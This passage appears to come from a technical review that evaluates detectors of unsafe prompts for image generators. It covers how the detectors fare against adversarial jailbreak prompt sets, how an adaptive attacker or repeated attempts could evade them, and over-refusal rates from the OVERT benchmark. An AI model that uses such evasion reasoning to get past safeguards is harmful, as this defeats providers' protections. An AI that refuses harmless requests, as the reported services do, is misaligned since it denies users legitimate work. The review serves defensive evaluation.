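These results are still useful because many people who try to get around a safeguard will reuse prompts that worked elsewhere. IGD, NDM and CSTI caught most of these prompts without training on any adversarial examples, so they can't have relied on memorising the style of a particular attack.

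None of these tests included an attacker who knew about the detector. Such an attacker is harder to resist because they can search beyond existing prompts for one that both produces an unsafe image and gets past this particular detector.

The convergence argument implies that a successful prompt must lead to an unsafe picture, but the classifier may not recognise every route to one. The small training sets of IGD and CSTI can't cover every kind of unsafe picture, and both detectors miss some unsafe requests even on plain prompts. A TPR of 95% is an average over a fixed list of prompts, whereas an attacker needs only one prompt that the detector misses.

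Repeated attempts matter even if the attacker knows nothing about the detector. If each prompt had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 prompts passed would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Real attempts are not independent, since a detector that catches one prompt will probably catch a similar one. A prompt that passes would also have to produce the intended picture. But the calculation shows why a detector with a high TPR on single prompts may still not stop a persistent user.

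Liu et al. and Sun et al. have published their code, so an attacker can study those designs in advance. A provider that trains its own version on private data reveals less to attackers, but secrecy doesn't fix the detector's errors.

### Prompts that don't work

Many adversarial prompts fail to produce an unsafe picture. In Sun and colleagues' test, the failure rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 ranged from 9% for MMA-Diffusion to 26.5% for one of the SneakyPrompt sets. Failures are much more common on current models. The Alibaba team generated pictures with five current models and used a vision-language model to check the pictures for pornography.

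| Generator | Ring-A-Bell prompts that gave a pornographic picture | MMA-Diffusion prompts that gave a pornographic picture |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 50.00% | 11.17% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 44.83% | 2.66% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 60.34% | 25.53% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 52.78% | 1.24% |
| InternVL-U | 44.83% | 4.73% |

*InGuard* points out that both collections were tuned against earlier models, so these figures show how well the old attacks transfer to new ones.

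Flagging an adversarial prompt that fails to produce an unsafe picture can count for or against a detector, depending on whether the labels describe the prompt or the picture. Suppose 100 adversarial prompts produce 10 unsafe pictures. Detector A flags 90 prompts, including the 10 that work, and detector B flags only those 10. If the labels describe the prompts, A catches 90 of 100 and B catches 10, but if they describe the pictures, both catch all 10 and A has 80 false positives.

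| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR if every adversarial prompt counts as unsafe | 90% | 10% |
| TPR if only prompts with unsafe pictures count | 100% | 100% |
| FPR among prompts with harmless pictures | 89% | 0% |

Detector A looks far better by the first measure but predicts the picture less accurately. The tests of IGD, NDM and CSTI use the first measure, while the Wukong test uses labels of the pictures.

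Whether a detector should flag adversarial prompts that fail to produce unsafe pictures depends on the policy. Li and colleagues want CSTI to stop risky requests whether or not they succeed, partly because even a failed attempt may spoil the picture. A provider might also want to know that someone is trying to get around its safeguards. But if the aim is only to withhold unsafe pictures, a flag on a failed prompt is a false alarm.

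The failures also affect the convergence argument, which applies only to prompts that work. On Z-Image, CSTI flagged 92.90% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. If about 11% of them produce pornography on that model, as on Z-Image-Turbo, then CSTI flagged more than 80% of the prompts even though their pictures weren't pornographic. Convergence towards a pornographic picture can't explain those flags. The pictures may have been suggestive or contained milder nudity, or CSTI may have responded to the unusual wording. Adding harmless prompts with equally unusual wording to the test would help separate these explanations.

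On Stable Diffusion 2.1, IGD caught 95% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts at a 7% FPR, but Sun and colleagues found that only 45.3% of such prompts produced a sexual picture on that model. If the two samples behave alike, about half of the prompts were flagged even though they didn't produce a sexual picture. IGD's TPR of 36.85% on Z-Image isn't clearly a failure, because many of the prompts it didn't flag may have produced harmless pictures.

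The published figures for NDM limit how much this matters. Even if every prompt it missed would have produced a sexual picture, NDM still caught most of the prompts that would have produced one.

| Test prompts | Gave a sexual picture without safeguards | Missed by NDM | Largest possible share of working prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 90.9% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 78.5% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
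| SneakyPrompt, first set | 76.0% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| SneakyPrompt, second set | 73.5% | 6.5% | 8.8% |

The last column is the share of prompts missed divided by the share that worked. By this measure, NDM caught at least 91% of the working prompts in every collection on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The same calculation is of little use for CSTI on Z-Image. CSTI missed 7.1% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, and if only 11.17% of the prompts work on that model, it could have missed anywhere from none to 64% of the working ones.

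## False alarms and whether the tests measure unsafe content

Yang and colleagues trained IGD on I2P prompts and MSCOCO captions, and Sun and colleagues fitted NDM on the same two sources, which differ in style as well as safety. People who write prompts for AI art often name an artist, a medium or a kind of lighting, while the captions describe everyday photographs in plain sentences. A classifier could therefore separate the two sets well just by distinguishing art from everyday photographs. Such a classifier would flag a request for an oil painting of a castle, and it might pass a plainly worded request for a violent photograph.

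IGD's results on adversarial prompts don't remove this doubt, because the harmless half of those tests also consisted of MSCOCO captions.

### What a perfect detector would score

Yang and colleagues set out to predict whether the picture will be unsafe, but their test counts every I2P prompt as unsafe. Suppose 39% of I2P prompts lead to an inappropriate picture, the share that Schramowski and colleagues measured. A detector that was always right about the picture would then flag about 252 of the 647 I2P prompts and none of the 647 captions. The test would count the other 395 I2P prompts as misses, so the detector's accuracy would be

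(252 + 647) / 1,294 = 69.5%

IGD's accuracy was about 91%, so it was not simply predicting whether each picture would be unsafe. It flagged about 575 of the I2P prompts, and if the 39% figure is roughly right for this sample, at least 323 of those would have given harmless pictures. These flags may still be useful, since most I2P prompts give an unsafe picture with at least one seed in ten. But the test can't show whether a detector is responding to the risk in a prompt or to the gallery the prompt came from.

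Training an ordinary text classifier on IGD's 2,800 training prompts and running it on the same test as a baseline would help to settle this. If the classifier also reached an AUROC of about 95%, IGD's score on plain prompts would be little evidence that the predicted noise is useful. The seven filters in the published comparison can't serve as this baseline because their developers trained them on other data.

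Some evidence suggests that NDM does not use prompt length as a shortcut. MSCOCO captions are usually about ten words long, while I2P prompts vary widely in length. Sun and colleagues divided I2P prompts into eight groups by length, from under 10 tokens to over 70, and NDM worked about equally well on all of them. A detector that relied on length should have done worse on the short prompts.

### Results on 4chan and Lexica prompts

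The best evidence that IGD recognises more than an art style comes from prompts taken from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for toxic and racist posts. Yang and colleagues used 500 of these prompts from an existing collection. The collection's creators had selected posts with high toxicity scores and a sentence structure similar to MSCOCO captions. According to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), which uses the same collection, the creators also generated a picture from each post and kept the 500 posts that best described their pictures.

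Yang and colleagues also tested 404 prompts from Lexica, found by searching the site for 66 keywords related to unsafe content. The harmless examples were presumably an equal number of MSCOCO captions, as before.

| Detector | 4chan, accuracy | 4chan, AUROC | Lexica, accuracy | Lexica, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify (text classifier) | 99.70% | 99.95% | 51.86% | 48.68% |
| OpenAI moderation | 95.00% | 99.87% | 52.60% | 78.24% |
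| Azure AI Content Safety | 94.70% | 96.46% | 53.47% | 50.50% |
| Latent Guard | 90.40% | 96.41% | 62.38% | 72.35% |
| IGD | 89.70% | 94.78% | 93.19% | 97.06% |
| GuardT2I | 74.40% | 92.71% | 50.87% | 87.20% |

IGD's accuracy on the 4chan prompts was only about one point lower than on I2P. The 4chan prompts are forum posts with caption-like sentences and don't read like prompts for digital art, so a classifier that had learned to recognise only the art style should have missed most of them.

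Although the posts and MSCOCO captions have similar sentence structures, the posts contain offensive words that never appear in MSCOCO. These words change the predicted noise whether or not the picture turns out to be unsafe. IGD may also have learned what ordinary captions look like and flagged everything else. Ruling that out would require testing it on harmless prompts that don't resemble MSCOCO captions, such as harmless ones from Lexica.

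Four of the text filters did better than IGD on the 4chan prompts. The dataset's creators had selected the posts with Perspective, a toxicity scorer from the Google unit Jigsaw. Detoxify's developers trained it on Jigsaw data, so its near-perfect score is expected. Still, the gap is large in practice, since at a 95% true positive rate OpenAI's service flagged 0.6% of the harmless captions and IGD flagged 28%. For openly offensive prompts, a text filter would serve a provider better than IGD.

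The Lexica result is much weaker evidence about style. Yang and colleagues describe both collections as external, but I2P's prompts also came from Lexica, so a detector that recognised the site's typical prompts would do well on both I2P and the Lexica collection. These two may also share some prompts.

### Harmless prompts that look unsafe

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for false alarms, in which a model refuses a harmless request. It has 4,600 harmless prompts that a filter might mistake for unsafe ones. For example, FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL·E 3 refused a prompt for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it.

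The prompts went through four stages:

1. Cheng and colleagues started with harmless questions that language models tend to refuse, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into requests for pictures. For violence and discrimination, where the existing questions were too mild or too absurd, Gemini wrote new prompts.
2. Gemini then judged whether each prompt was really harmless. People checked 100 prompts per category, and in every category they agreed with more than 92% of Gemini's "harmless" verdicts.
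3. A program removed near-duplicates.
4. Another model, Chameleon-7B, received each prompt eight times. Only prompts that it refused often enough stayed in the benchmark.

A smaller version, OVERT-mini, has 200 prompts in each of nine categories. Gemini rewrote these prompts into harmful versions, 1,785 of which passed the checks. The table shows how five image services handled both sets in 2025, counting two ways of using DALL·E 3 separately.

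| Service | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused or answered with a harmless picture |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with its safety checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Services that stopped more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. The API version of DALL·E 3 was an exception, because it refused fewer harmless prompts than FLUX1.1-Pro or Imagen 3 but stopped more harmful ones.

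Li and colleagues used OVERT-mini to compare CSTI with other detectors. They adapted the trainable ones on 200 of the harmless prompts and tested every detector on the other 1,600.

| Detector | False positives, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | False positives, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 38.43% | 38.43% |
| GuardT2I | 32.50% | 26.13% |
| Wukong | 20.38% | 18.21% |
| Latent Guard | 16.38% | 14.20% |
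| IGD | 15.78% | 16.24% |
| DAG (detection only) | 7.78% | 8.11% |
| CSTI | 5.27% | 8.25% |

Two of the internal detectors, IGD and Wukong, did no better than Latent Guard on Stable Diffusion 3.5, even though they were trained on OVERT prompts and Latent Guard kept its released settings. Reading the generator's internal values is evidently not enough to prevent false alarms.

CSTI's low false positive rates are encouraging, but Li and colleagues don't report how many unsafe prompts the adapted detectors still caught. This omission matters because a detector with a low false positive rate can still miss unsafe prompts, as DAG tends to do with most violence prompts. Training on 200 harmless prompts with alarming words could have made the adapted detectors less sensitive to harmful prompts with the same words.

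The average also covers many prompts that have little to do with nudity or violence, which CSTI's detectors are designed to detect. Four of OVERT's nine categories concern privacy, copyright and discrimination, and only two concern sexual content and violence. If the 1,600 test prompts are spread evenly across the categories, about 356 belong to those two. CSTI raised about 84 false alarms on Stable Diffusion 1.4. If all of them were on those 356 prompts, the false positive rate for those prompts would be 24%, compared with the 5% average. The true rate is probably between these two figures, and a breakdown by category would show it.

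Some of these false alarms may also have correctly flagged harmful images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated images for nearly all the harmless prompts, and a panel of vision-language models judged 10.8% of them harmful. The share was 6% for sexual content and 6% for violence.

### How CSTI sets its threshold

In the main comparison of detectors, Li and colleagues chose each threshold using the harmless test prompts themselves. For real use, CSTI has a separate rule. It needs a set of harmless prompts that played no part in training, called the calibration set. For a new prompt with risk score s, the program computes

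p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. CSTI flags the prompt if p is no larger than a chosen limit, α.

Suppose nine calibration prompts score −2.1, −1.8, −1.5, −1.2, −0.9, −0.6, −0.2, 0.3 and 1.1, and α is 0.2. If a new prompt scores 0.5, only one calibration score is at least as high, so p = 2/10 = 0.2 and CSTI flags it. If the new prompt scores 0.1, two calibration scores are higher, so p = 3/10 = 0.3 and generation continues.

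If the new prompt is harmless and comes from the same mix of requests as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It lands in the top two 20% of the time, so the false positive rate is 20%, which is the chosen limit. This is true however good the detector is. A detector that assigned random scores would have the same false positive rate, but it would catch only 20% of unsafe prompts.

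Li and colleagues used 200 calibration prompts and α = 0.075, so CSTI flags a prompt if at most 14 of the 200 score at least as high as it does. Averaged over many possible calibration sets, this should happen for 15/201, or 7.5%, of harmless prompts. With any particular set of 200, the rate would usually be between about 4% and 11%.

The measured false positive rates don't fit this rule well. Averaged over generators and concepts, they were 15.9% for a detector using only step 5, 13.5% for step 10, 10.4% for step 15 and 4.2% for all three steps combined. Li and colleagues conclude that the steps provide complementary information, which reduces false positives. But the rule should have kept the rate near 7.5% for all four versions, so a better detector should have caught more unsafe prompts rather than produced fewer false positives.

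Rates twice the limit suggest that the calibration and test prompts came from different mixes, or that the single-step versions contain a mistake. The guarantee depends on the two sets being exchangeable, meaning that swapping prompts between them would not change the statistics. If they were not exchangeable in a laboratory test, the mismatch would probably be larger in a real service, where requests change with the news, the season and the customers.

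Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies only to harmless requests as a whole. Suppose a detector flags half of all anatomical drawings, which make up 5% of harmless requests, and 5% of everything else. Its overall rate is

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 5% = 7.25%

which is within the limit, although medical illustrators would find the service almost unusable. To protect a particular group of users, a provider would need a separate calibration set for that group.

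The limit also applies to each detector separately. If a provider ran seven detectors, one for each NSFW category, each with a 5% false positive rate and independent errors, 30% of harmless requests would trigger at least one of them. In practice the false alarms would overlap more, so the total would be lower but still above 5%.

### When unsafe requests are rare

Test sets are usually half unsafe, but on many services most requests are harmless. Suppose that 1% of requests are unsafe, so 10,000 requests include 100 unsafe and 9,900 harmless ones. A detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 95 of the unsafe requests and 495 of the harmless ones. The share of its flags that are correct is

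95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

The table repeats this calculation for other settings.

| Setting | Unsafe requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% TPR, 5% FPR | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| IGD at its standard threshold | 89 | 689 | 11% |
| IGD at 95% TPR, 26% FPR | 95 | 2,586 | 3.5% |
| 95% TPR, 0.1% FPR | 95 | 10 | about 90% |

With IGD set to catch 95% of unsafe prompts, about 27 of every 28 flags would be wrong. The actual share may be even higher, because Yang and colleagues measured the 26% false alarm rate on captions of everyday photographs, which should be among the easiest harmless prompts to recognise.

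These results depend heavily on the assumption that 1% of requests are unsafe. If 10% were unsafe, 68% of the flags from the detector in the first row would be correct. The share of correct flags matters less if the provider sends flagged pictures to an image filter instead of refusing them.

A provider that refuses flagged requests outright would probably want most flags to be correct. If 1% of requests are unsafe, this requires a false positive rate below 1%, and getting 90% of flags correct would require a rate of about 0.1%. The existing tests are too small to measure such rates. Li and colleagues used 300 harmless prompts, and even a detector that flagged none of them could have an actual false positive rate of up to about 1%.

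### How reliable the labels are

Labelling every picture avoids the problem with I2P, but the labels usually come from vision-language models, which also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues used mainly GPT-4o-mini to label the pictures for training and testing Wukong. In the OVERT study, Cheng and colleagues took the majority verdict of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pixtral 12B). If each model mislabelled 10% of pictures, independently of the others, the majority would mislabel only 2.8%. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

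Even accurate labels can distort test results when unsafe pictures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are unsafe, and a labeller is right about 98% of both safe and unsafe pictures, roughly the accuracy InGuard reported for its labels. The labeller correctly marks 98 pictures as unsafe but also marks 198 harmless ones. A perfect detector would then appear to miss two thirds of the pictures labelled unsafe. To measure a detector under realistic conditions, people therefore need to check at least the pictures that the labeller or the detector flags.

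Labels can also depend on whether the labeller sees the prompt. Cheng and colleagues gave their models both the prompt and the picture, because a picture that violates someone's privacy, for example, can look ordinary by itself. But alarming words in the prompt may lead a model to judge an ordinary picture more harshly. For Wukong, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini only the picture, which is better suited to testing whether a detector predicts whether the picture itself will be unsafe.

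### Where NSFW begins

Some disagreements about labels come from different definitions of unsafe content rather than from mistakes. For I2P, Schramowski and colleagues counted a picture as inappropriate if it might offend, insult or threaten a viewer or cause anxiety, so a photograph of a surgical wound could qualify. OVERT's definition of sexual content excludes sex education and wellness. A drawing for a biology lesson could therefore be unsafe under I2P's definition and harmless under OVERT's.

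Some of OVERT's labels are also doubtful. In a pair of prompts about people planning heroin-smuggling routes, OVERT labels the version set in a video game harmless and the one set in a warehouse harmful. Yet the warehouse picture would show only people around a map, a common scene in crime films. DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT and FLUX1.1-Pro both refused more harmless prompts about illegal activities than harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues see this as a possible critical flaw in the filters, but it could also mean that the difference between harmless and harmful prompts in this category is too fine to show in the pictures.

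Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that no universal definition of a harmful prompt exists, and they designed their procedure so that a provider can change the instructions to produce a test set for its own rules. Schramowski and colleagues note that a professional artist and a four-year-old have different requirements, and they offer four strengths of steering. A detector trained on one fixed set of labels is less flexible. Moving its threshold makes it stricter or more lenient overall, but can't make it accept nude paintings while rejecting nude photographs unless its training labels made that distinction.

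### Whose requests a detector refuses

The OVERT results give some idea of which users overcautious filters affect most. Imagen 3 refused 68% of the harmless prompts related to sexual content, and FLUX1.1-Pro refused 62%. These prompts are the closest in the benchmark to what a figure painter, health educator or medical illustrator might request, though Cheng and colleagues don't report results for art or medicine separately. FLUX1.1-Pro also refused 34.5% of the harmless prompts in the discrimination category, which describe people by characteristics such as religion or ethnicity.

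Rephrasing a harmless request doesn't always prevent a refusal. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the harmless prompts to get them accepted. Of the rewritten prompts related to sexual content, Imagen 3 still refused about half, and only 66% kept their original meaning. By the convergence argument, rephrasing should help even less against a detector inside the generator.

An internal detector can also reproduce the generator's biases. Schramowski and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, prompting it with only the country's adjective and the word "body". NudeNet found explicit nudity in 35% of the pictures on average, but in over 75% of those for Japan. They traced this to the training data, where 90% of the 100 pictures closest to "japanese body" showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% for all 50 countries.

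A detector that perfectly predicted which of these requests would produce NSFW pictures would block more than three quarters of the Japanese requests and about a third of the others. The usual measures would count no errors, even though the users it refused hadn't asked for anything sexual. Sun and colleagues describe such cases as "implicit malicious intention", but the user may not have intended anything malicious. Steering is a better response here than refusal because it can give users the clothed figure they probably wanted.

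A less accurate detector could do more harm. If most of the training examples that mention a nationality are unsafe, the detector may learn to associate that nationality with unsafe content and stop harmless pictures too. To test for this, researchers would have to compare false positive rates between groups, using only pictures that people had judged harmless.

### A test without the style problem

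A better test would use pairs of prompts that have the same style, length and setting and differ only in the unsafe element. The pairs would cover several styles, including photographs, paintings and cartoons, so that style couldn't predict a picture's label. The researchers would generate pictures from each prompt with several seeds, label each picture, and have people check the labels.

Parts of such a test already exist, since CoPro and OVERT-mini both include matched harmless and harmful prompts. Wukong's AUROC of 0.94 on CoPro is probably the closest published result, because Liu and colleagues labelled the pictures. But they added MSCOCO captions to their test data, which may have made the task easier.

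The possible effect is easy to calculate, because an AUROC over two kinds of harmless examples is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind. Suppose half the harmless examples were MSCOCO captions and Wukong's AUROC against those was 0.99. Its AUROC against the matched prompts would then have to be about 0.88 to give the reported average:

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.935

Liu and colleagues don't give the actual share of captions, so separate scores for the two kinds would be useful.

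The strictest comparison is between pictures generated from the same prompt. Suppose ten seeds give four unsafe and six harmless pictures, which form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one unsafe and one harmless picture. A prompt filter gives all ten pictures the same score, so it can do no better than chance, and neither can an internal detector that recognises only the prompt's style or subject. If a detector gives the unsafe picture the higher score in 18 of the 24 pairs, its AUROC for this prompt is 0.75, and its advantage over chance must come from information about the individual pictures.

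Liu and colleagues labelled ten pictures for each prompt in Wukong-Demons and recorded the seeds. Their published evaluation uses one random seed per prompt, but anyone with the same model and settings could regenerate the internal signals for all ten pictures and run this comparison on Wukong, IGD and CSTI.
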